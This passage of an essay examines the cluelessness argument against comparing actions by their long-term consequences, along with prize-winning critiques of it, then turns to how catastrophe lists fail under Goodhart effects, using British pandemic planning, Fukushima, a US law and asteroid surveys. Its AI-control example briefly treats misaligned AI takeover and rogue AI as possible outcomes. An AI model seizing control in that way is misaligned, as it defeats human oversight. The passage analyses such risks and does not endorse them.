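1. **Normative.** An impartial comparison of consequences justifies preferring A to B only if you have grounds to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to take all the consequences into account, would give A the higher expected value.
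2. **Conceptual.** If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no such grounds, and you can't make up for this with a best guess.
3. **Empirical.** When it comes to the whole future, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

The conclusion is that impartial concern for the future does not determine which actions are better, not that all actions are equally good. People therefore have to choose on other grounds, such as honesty or care for those close to them.

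DiGiovanni represents coarse understanding with imprecise credences. The entry "misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and another in which it leaves people 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Within the entry, these futures could have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, or of 20 and 80. If we assign them invented values of 0 and 10, the entry is worth 2 under the first set of probabilities and 8 under the second. DiGiovanni keeps both answers instead of averaging them to 5, because he sees no reason to weight them equally or in any other particular way. An action's expected value is then a set of numbers, and action A is better than action B only if it does better under every reasonable set of probabilities. If each does better under some of them, the two are incomparable.

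Under this rule, knowing that a project is sure to help is not enough to justify choosing it. Suppose programme P would improve the future by between 1 and 3 points, while programme Q might do anything from 4 points of harm to 6 points of good. P is better than doing nothing and Q isn't, but P still isn't better than Q, because Q does more good under the weights most favourable to it.

Even research isn't obviously safe. DiGiovanni imagines someone who will later choose something like Q if she does nothing now, and something like P if she spends the time on research. Since P is no better than Q, she has no reason to do the research. He admits that this picture is oversimplified, and it leaves out the main attraction of research. If she could learn whether Q would help or harm before she had to decide, she could choose Q only in the cases where it helped. She would then do at least as well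 as before under every set of weights, as long as the research used few resources and had no side effects.

The empirical premise relies on biased sampling of effects and on coarse categories. Even if a compiler covers every possible future by dividing them according to a few features, such as whether AI systems can suffer and whether the public sympathises with them, each category still has a residual of its own. DiGiovanni points out that nobody can value a category like "AI systems can suffer and the public doesn't care" without imagining more specific futures inside it, and the compiler will fail to think of some of those.

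His worked example is research on AI control, ways to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. He sorts the future by who ends up in lasting charge of it: rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, or a catch-all "other". He then gives ranges for how the research would change the probability of each outcome and for how good each outcome would be. Within those ranges, he finds three pairs of estimates where changing one or two assumptions reverses the result.

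| What changes | Net effect on the more favourable estimate | Net effect on the less favourable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2 or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers or raises the chance of rogue AI by half a percentage point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Avoiding rogue AI leads to benevolent humans, or mostly to "other" futures | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

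The value assigned to the catch-all affects these results more than it seems to. In the middle row, a future under rogue AI is worth 0, so making it more likely doesn't in itself lower the total. The loss comes entirely from the "other" futures it replaces, which have a value of 0.5 each in these estimates. Someone who valued the unlisted futures at 0 would get the same positive result on both estimates in that row.

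DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air". They show that the sign *can* change within ranges like these, so the argument depends on whether reasonable ranges have to be so wide.

### Whether the ranges have to be so wide

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill deny that they do, and so reject the empirical premise. In a 2021 paper, which DiGiovanni quotes, they defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. They are willing to work with sets of credences, but they don't think any reasonable set includes one on which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life for every $100,000. If they are right, the work looks good under every set of weights, so imprecision doesn't weaken the case for it.

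The pandemic programme gains 0.33 percentage points from the named entry. If its effect on unforeseen risk could reasonably be anything from a 2 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise, the net gain is between 0.17 and 0.40 points, so the programme is better than doing nothing even though the exact gain is unknown. If the range extends to a 15 per cent rise, the worst case is a net loss of 0.17 points, and we can no longer say that the programme is better than doing nothing. A rise of 10 per cent would cancel the gain, so the two sides disagree about whether a larger rise is reasonable to believe.

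Greaves and MacAskill give a lower limit on how much good the work does, and DiGiovanni replies that their figure badly understates how easily such work could do harm. For example, control research might make AI companies complacent, or affect the race between them in a way that leads to a war with new weapons of mass destruction. These stories are plausible, and a lower limit on the benefits doesn't rebut them without a reason to think that the harms are improbable or that the benefits outweigh them.

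DiGiovanni's conclusion is harder to defend, though, because it covers every pair of actions. On his view, impartial concern for the future doesn't even favour funding the vaccine programme over releasing the virus. He can rightly say that other moral reasons forbid releasing it, but many people will still feel more certain that releasing the virus is worse for the world than they are of any premise about idealised expected values. A more modest claim, that only some long-term comparisons fail, would be easier to accept and would still be a problem for anyone who ranks priorities from a list. It would require working out case by case which comparisons fail, using break-even figures like the 10 per cent above.

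### What the critics have tried

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran an essay competition for critiques of the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* gives the deadline as 14 August and lists challenging a specific premise as one possible approach. The funder Macroscopic Ventures provided the prizes, and the forum post *announcing cluelessness critiques competition* says entries could in principle influence its funding priorities, though the bar for that was high.

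The forum received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges awarded three main prizes but withheld a further one of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. That decision is weak evidence about whether the critics were right, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had supplied key points of the argument, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. The third was the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. The judges' published comments are more informative than their decision.

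In an essay that won first prize, Elliott Thornley objects to the argument's normative premise because it can permit actions that aren't the best on any reasonable set of credences. He also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, even for someone who accepts imprecise credences. For example, a researcher might have two reasonable sets of credences and be unable to choose between them.

| Option | Expected value on one set | Expected value on the other |
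|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause in AI development | 10 | 0 |
| Work at a relatively careful AI company | 0 | 10 |
| Divide her time and do both badly | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between campaigning and the company | 5 | 5 |

Neither campaigning nor the company job is better than dividing her time, since each does worse on one of the sets of credences. But on both sets, the coin toss does better than dividing her time. So she is justified in preferring one option to another on impartial grounds, which the argument says never happens. Thornley advises ruling out options that aren't best on any set of credences, where one can identify them, and picking one that is uniquely best on at least one set.

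Clifton called this a "really neat argument", and it does seem to refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, provided that we can justifiably prefer one option to another when it does better on every set of credences. It helps much less with the decision itself. Campaigning and the company job both pass Thornley's test, and each may look terrible on the credences that favour the other. Clifton thinks such weak support shouldn't override a person's other moral views, and he doubts that people can tell in practice which options pass. The coin is also awkward, because if it lands on campaigning, the researcher is left with an option that was never better than dividing her time, and she has to stick to her plan after the reason for it seems to have gone.

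Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, challenges the conceptual premise by attacking the rule that A is better than B only if it does better under every reasonable set of credences. If a thousand reasonable sets favour A and one favours B, the rule treats A and B as incomparable, just as it would if the sets were evenly split. Vinding would instead measure the degree to which one option is better than another. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A programme that would change the future by between −0.1 and +0.5 points has a midpoint of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.3. Doing nothing is exactly 0, so the programme is better than doing nothing to degree 0.67. If its range were −0.4 to +0.5, the degree would be 0.11. A degree above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap.

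This fits the way people talk about evidence, and it removes the sudden jump from "better" to "can't say". But the formula relies on the ends of the ranges, which people know least about. If the programme's worst case were −0.9 instead of −0.1, the degree would fall from 0.67 to −0.29, and doing nothing would look better. Clifton similarly objects that the limits of anyone's credences are too fuzzy for the method to give an answer. Mogensen wasn't sure what the degrees mean, since whether to prefer A is a yes-or-no question. The objection to the all-or-nothing rule seems sound, but Vinding's replacement requires a principled way to say how bad the worst case could be, which we don't have.

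A more familiar reply to the conceptual premise is that people should act on their best guess, as the title of Michael Dickens's shortlisted essay recommends. The funder has to choose even if she refuses to compare her options. Good forecasters also make useful predictions about wars and elections without being aware of every way events could go. Both points are true, but having to choose doesn't show that one choice is better than another, and the forecasters' record comes from questions that are answered within a few years. As in the persuasion tournament, that record offers little help in deciding whose best guess about the far future to use.

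The other second-prize essay, by someone writing as Impartial Partially, rejects the normative premise. It defends a form of *bracketing*, which means deciding on the basis of the consequences you aren't clueless about and setting the rest aside. In the essay's version, you ask which action would be better for each affected person, then combine the answers, leaving out anyone for whom you can't tell. If action B would clearly be better for one person and you can't tell which action would be better for anyone else, you should do B, since nobody else has a complaint against it. The argument for this is that altruistic reasons come from particular people, not from a total across everyone.

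DiGiovanni thought this was the right approach to the question, and the essay moved him somewhat towards its version of bracketing. He worries that bracketing won't settle real choices. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the clear answers conflict, and it is unclear how they balance. Mogensen raises the problem of who counts as a person here. If different people will exist depending on what you do, you can invent a name for "whoever would exist if you chose B", and choosing A may then be worse for the bearer of that name.

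Bracketing is a promising challenge to the premise because it offers a reason other than convenience for leaving things out. It might support some work on preventing extinction, though not for the usual longtermist reason, which depends on the far future that bracketing sets aside. If an engineered pandemic would kill everyone now alive, cutting a 1 in 30 risk of one by a tenth would save about 27 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, and we can see that this is good for them without knowing anything about the year 10,000. But bracketing the far future doesn't remove the unlisted dangers of this century. If some other, unforeseen danger had a 1 in 30 chance of killing everyone, and the programme raised that chance by a tenth, about 27 million more of the same people would die in expectation. The funder would still need some way to judge how likely the programme was to do this.

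## What happens when the list becomes a target

Goodhart's law predicts that a list of catastrophes will become a worse guide to the danger once funders start choosing programmes from it. All four variants of the law could apply, but the evidence for them is uneven. British records from before Covid-19 appear to show the extremal and causal variants, though nobody involved used those names. The regressional variant follows from statistics, but nobody has measured it on a catastrophe list. The evidence for the adversarial variant is mostly that people have a motive to game the list.

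### Why the top entry is probably too high

A list can mislead even if everyone who works on it is honest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose three projects are all really worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one's value with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

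Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment but don't remove it. When the true values are one unit apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best project 73 per cent of the time, but the chooser still expects 0.54 too much. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure from the original paper's 0.22, which resulted from a simulation error. Longer lists increase the disappointment. With 30 equally good options, it is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

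Errors in catastrophe probabilities are better measured as factors. Suppose a list has nine dangers, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, about the error Ord allows for in his table, the highest estimate will typically be five times too high, at about 1 in 200. On a list of 30 such dangers, it will be about nine times too high.

If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top entry is still the funder's best choice. The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are much more uncertain than others, because uncertain estimates vary more and so reach the top more often.

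Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what you would have expected before seeing it, and to move the vague ones further. The weight an estimate keeps is

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

Suppose a reader expects a typical danger to have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and true values to vary around that by a factor of ten. The spreads are on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts as one step.

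| Entry | Estimate | Typical error | Weight kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 1 in 50 | Factor of 2 | 0.92 | 1 in 64 |
| Speculative | 1 in 20 | Factor of 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 140 |

The speculative entry starts well ahead of the other but is less than half as likely after the correction. This result depends heavily on the starting expectation. A reader who expected new technologies to have a probability of around 1 in 50 would correct the speculative entry only to about 1 in 32, and it would still rank above the other. The correction therefore can't settle an argument about AI between people who disagree about what to expect from a new technology.

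### Large budgets, blocked paths and reworded entries

A ranking that works for a small budget can fail for a large one, which is the extremal variant. Suppose a telescope survey does twice as much good as a vaccine programme with the first £10 million, but each further £10 million does half as much as the last, because the easy objects come first. The vaccine programme does the same amount of good with every £10 million. In invented units, the totals are:

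| Budget | All on telescopes | All on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 2 | 1 |
| £20 million | 3 | 2 |
| £100 million | 4 | 10 |

A funder who learned from small grants to buy telescopes first would waste most of a large grant. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this model insufficiency, meaning that a simple rule fitted the cases people had seen but not larger ones. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the process itself works differently at the extreme. For example, a small grant for virus research might go to experienced people in an existing laboratory. A grant a thousand times as large would require new laboratories and newly trained staff, and might create more danger than it removed. Both examples are inferences about what could happen, not documented cases.

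In the causal variant, the funder acts on the listed path to a catastrophe, but the catastrophe can still happen by another path. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will deliberately release an engineered virus this century, with 0.6 points coming from people who would order the DNA from a company and 0.4 from people who would get it some other way. If perfect screening stops every such order but half of the people it stops find another way, the total falls only to 0.7 per cent, rather than the 0.4 per cent a reader would expect from the list. This kind of substitution matters mainly for dangers that people cause on purpose, rather than natural ones such as asteroid impacts.

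The adversarial variant requires someone who wants a particular entry to be rated highly. In the earlier example of partition dependence, nuclear war's share of the total rose from 13 to 25 per cent when the compiler divided it into six parts. A campaigner who knew this would have a reason to ask for more headings for her cause. She could also describe her cause as a driver of every other danger, or widen its definition to include another campaigner's cause.

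She could do this without saying anything false. If three honest teams estimate the same danger, each with a typical error of a factor of three, the highest of their figures will typically be two and a half times too high, and she can quote that one. Nobody seems to have documented a case of someone doing this to get a place on a catastrophe list. Such a case would be hard to document, because someone who rewords an entry to win money would submit the same text as someone who sincerely thinks the old wording was too narrow.

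### Britain's influenza scenario

The best-documented case is the British government's list of emergencies the country might face. Before Covid-19, the Cabinet Office compiled secret assessments of these emergencies, and from 2008 it published a version called the National Risk Register. For each group of risks, officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for everyone to plan around. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that there were only two such scenarios for infectious disease in people.

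| Assessment | Deaths from an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 was both a new disease and a pandemic, so it fit neither column. The low figures in the second column came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, also caused by a coronavirus. In 2019 the scenario for that column assumed basic contact tracing would control the disease, while the influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures at all. As a result, nobody prepared to use contact tracing in a large outbreak.

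This resembles the extremal variant. Officials let influenza stand for all pandemics, which failed once the virus was different enough. The 2011 strategy for an influenza pandemic was supposed to be adaptable, an idea people summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government virtually abandoned the strategy in 2020.

The records also contain something close to the causal variant, in which the measure improves but the thing it stands for does not. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly included the claim that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one covering the whole country, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. In Wales, the scores in the government's own risk register implied that the government had become better at coping with a pandemic. The most senior Welsh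 official later admitted that the entries were too general and had probably given "inappropriate assurance". None of this shows that anyone set out to deceive, since a busy reader who sees the entry "plan in place" has no reason to ask for the plan.

Officials had reasons for keeping the list short. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the secretariat that compiled it, said nobody could reasonably plan for everything and her staff didn't have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and the report says it still is.

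Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, thought that planning to cope with mass death instead of preventing it was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. The 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die, or 837,500 people in a country of 67 million. Hancock had been in charge of that strategy for a year and a half, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and his point is strong. If officials had added a coronavirus scenario and assumed that nobody could stop that virus either, the country would have been little better prepared.

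A minimum probability for inclusion can also keep some of the most severe scenarios off a list. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, which is about 1 in 1,000 per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000 per century. A list with this cut-off could include pandemics but leave out natural pandemics that would end civilisation.

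The government has since changed the list. Its 2022 assessment uses more generic scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, and the public register of August 2023 has an entry for a pandemic caused by an unspecified respiratory pathogen. That entry still describes an outbreak without countermeasures, and its toll of up to 840,000 deaths is almost the same as before. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry welcomed the new scenarios but found no sign that the 2022 assessment considered how risks affect one another. It recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and for prevention. In response, the government announced a review of national resilience in July 2024.

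### The accidents that nuclear plants must survive

Nuclear regulators have used lists like this for much longer. A design-basis accident is one that designers must show their plant can survive without a dangerous release of radiation. Typical examples are a break in a large cooling pipe and the loss of power from the grid. Regulators call anything worse "beyond design basis". The list turns a vague demand for safety into something engineers can calculate and inspectors can check, but it also allows a company to stop once its plant can survive the listed accidents.

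On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high reached the plant, whose operator, TEPCO, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. Seawater flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment, much of which was in basements, and three reactors melted down.

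The plant had spare generators in case one broke down. Spares protect well against separate faults but very poorly against a flood that reaches all the generators. The plant also went through a long loss of all alternating-current power, which Japanese guidelines had told designers they needn't consider because someone would presumably restore the grid or start a generator.

The list was not the only cause. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it asked for further study instead of building defences. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Using a better estimate of the tsunami's height would have saved Fukushima Daiichi without any change in the method.

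Still, it is risky to depend on getting the figure right when records of very large tsunamis are so sparse. In 2012 the American regulator ordered nuclear plants to be able to keep their fuel cool if an external event beyond the design basis knocked out their power. The plants bought portable pumps and generators, which work after a flood, a tornado or an event nobody has listed. Fukushima offers some support for this approach. One air-cooled generator there survived the water and supplied enough power to save the two reactors it could reach.

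### Six examples in an American law

The United States Congress put a list of catastrophes into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The definitions, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. These are given as "examples", so other threats can also qualify. Congress also asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for "a comprehensive list" of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.

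In practice, the examples served as the full list. The same six had appeared in an earlier version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, and they appear again in the U.S. Code's provision on which experts the Secretary should consult. The government then asked RAND, a research organisation, to assess six hazards. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the first five examples and artificial intelligence, with engineered viruses under pandemics. "Emerging technologies" had been narrowed mostly to AI. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom ranked first in 2002, has no chapter, and neither does permanent dictatorship. Because the law defines existential risk as human extinction only, a dictatorship would be covered only if it counted as a setback to civilisation.

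Nobody seems to have manipulated anything here. Six examples were convenient, and each group of people took them over from the last.

The law also calls for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues give likelihoods where they think the evidence allows, and explain why they do not focus on probabilities. They put very large volcanic eruptions at about one every 15,000 years, which gives a 0.2 per cent chance in 30 years. They found published estimates for nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. A total that combined these would be mostly a guess about nuclear war and AI.

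Willis and colleagues instead compare the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They recommend making plans where there is adequate evidence and doing research where there isn't. That is sensible, but if budgets funded the planning and neglected the research, the best-understood dangers would get the plans. Willis and colleagues find little evidence for judging the risk of a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen, which may be among the largest risks on the list. They partly guard against this problem by also recommending that planners adapt to uncertainties that research won't resolve, and they warn that there may be other risks nobody has noticed.

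An assessment can also cast doubt on an entry in the list it was given. In November 2024 Roger Pielke, writing for AEI, an American think tank, quoted the assessment's finding that even a century of deaths from climate change would not reach the threshold for a catastrophe. He concluded that climate change is serious but not an existential risk. That threshold is measured in deaths, however, and according to the assessment's summary, warming of more than 4°C, which has an estimated probability of under 1 per cent, could still be catastrophic. Both readings are possible because the law sets no minimum number of deaths, or amount of other damage, for an entry.

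### Asteroids, where the list worked

Putting a danger on a list can also achieve what its supporters hope. By the 1990s, scientists had persuaded politicians to take asteroid impacts seriously, and in 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids 1 km or more across within ten years. It missed the deadline slightly, but in 2011 it announced that it had found more than 90 per cent of them, and that none of those was due to hit the Earth in the next century.

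Before the survey, people could only estimate how often such asteroids hit the Earth, and Bostrom's figure comes to about 1 in 5,000 per century. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate whether it will hit, and one that will miss no longer adds to the estimated risk. If they have found 90 per cent of these asteroids and all of those will miss, only the other 10 per cent could still hit, and the estimated chance falls to about 1 in 50,000 per century. The estimate falls because astronomers have learned that most of the feared danger did not exist, not because they have deflected any asteroids.

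Goodhart's law had little effect in this case. The target was the number of large asteroids with known orbits, which is very close to what people wanted to know. Other astronomers can check an orbit, and asteroids don't react to being tracked. Few entries on a catastrophe list have all these advantages. For example, a count of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would miss secret ones.

The target for finding near-Earth asteroids left out comets from the outer solar system, which arrive with much less warning. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin. Asteroids of that size could destroy a region but would not threaten humanity, so spending on the search may now reduce existential risk less than it did at first. Protecting a region is still a good reason to continue.

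### Who chooses the entries

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's whole way of choosing risks was flawed. They called its most influential approach "techno-utopian", because it combines hopes for technologically enhanced humans with an ethics that adds up everyone's welfare and gives great weight to the far future. Few people share all these views, yet the views affect which outcomes count as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp also objected that the categories of risk were arbitrary, that researchers neglected what other fields know about assessing risk, and that fear of extinction could be used to justify dangerous measures such as worldwide surveillance. They wanted a wider range of people and disciplines involved, and judgements made more democratically.

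In a forum post about the paper, they described disputes with colleagues over whether publishing it would cost them or their institutions funding. This is the closest thing to evidence for the adversarial variant. It shows that researchers feared their writing about the field could affect their funding, but not that anyone changed an estimate. A grant-maker replied on the forum that such criticism would not count against them.

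One answer to their main criticism is that concern about extinction doesn't require the ethics they describe. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people can also care about extinction for the sake of those alive now, or out of duty to earlier generations. This answer works well for extinction but less well for Bostrom's "crunches", because some of those are catastrophes only if humanity ought to become something else.

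One can also fairly reply that the field was never uniform. Liu and colleagues had criticised the focus on hazards in 2018, and Avin and colleagues had proposed a classification based on critical systems. Cremer and Kemp could answer that the table people quote is Ord's, published two years later, and that it still lists mostly hazards.

Democratic procedures have weaknesses too. Elected ministers were responsible for the British list, which had no entry that fit Covid-19. A panel of citizens would probably rank pandemics higher in 2021 than in 2019, even though the long-term danger had changed little. Cremer and Kemp's case doesn't depend on citizens being better forecasters, though. Specialists should estimate how likely a virus is to escape, but they have no special authority to decide whether a contented world without enhanced humans is a catastrophe, because that is a question of values.

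### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can start by asking what a programme has changed in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised Britain's system for concentrating on creating groups, sub-groups and documents, which are easy to count. There is usually something better to measure for each risk on the list.

| Danger | Easy to report | Closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | An influenza plan exists | Days needed to test 100,000 people a day for an unknown disease |
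| Asteroids | Money spent on telescopes | Share of large asteroids with known orbits |
| Anything that blocks sunlight | Meetings held on food security | Months the country could feed everyone without a harvest |

The last row covers nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids together, so nobody can improve it by moving a problem from one heading to another. Another part of the American law works the same way. Whatever the catastrophe, the U.S. Code requires planners to assume that it has knocked out several kinds of infrastructure and left state governments largely unable to act, and to work out how people would get what they need.

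When a list records that a plan exists, the reviewer should ask to read the plan, find out who would carry it out, and call one of those people. These checks take an afternoon and would have revealed that the SARS plan was missing.

Plans also need testing against scenarios the planners haven't seen. An outside reviewer could write three, such as a virus that spreads before people feel ill, one that mainly kills children, and one that spreads through food. If a plan works only for the scenario it was written for, the reviewer has found an extremal failure before a real emergency. Three scenarios would partly answer Hammond's objection about staff. The scenarios should change every year and stay secret until the day of the test, or planners will start preparing for those three.

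To correct for the optimizer's curse, the reviewer can ask a second team to estimate the risk of the winning entry without telling them that it won or what the first team estimated. In the example of nine equal dangers, the first estimate for the winner was 1 in 200, but a second would typically be close to the true figure of 1 in 1,000. The funder should use the second estimate, or at least not the higher of the two. This doesn't help if both teams picked up a mistake from the same book.

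The effect of rewording is also easy to test. Somebody with no stake in the result can merge overlapping entries, split broad ones, and ask a new group of people for probabilities. If nuclear war ranks above pandemics only when it is split into six entries, its higher rank is a result of how the list was divided.

Finally, when a listed danger seems to have shrunk, the reviewer should check related dangers too. A fall in suspicious orders for DNA is good news if other signs of attempted misuse also fall. If they rise by the same amount, people have probably changed their method, and the funder should judge the programme by its effect on total attempted misuse.
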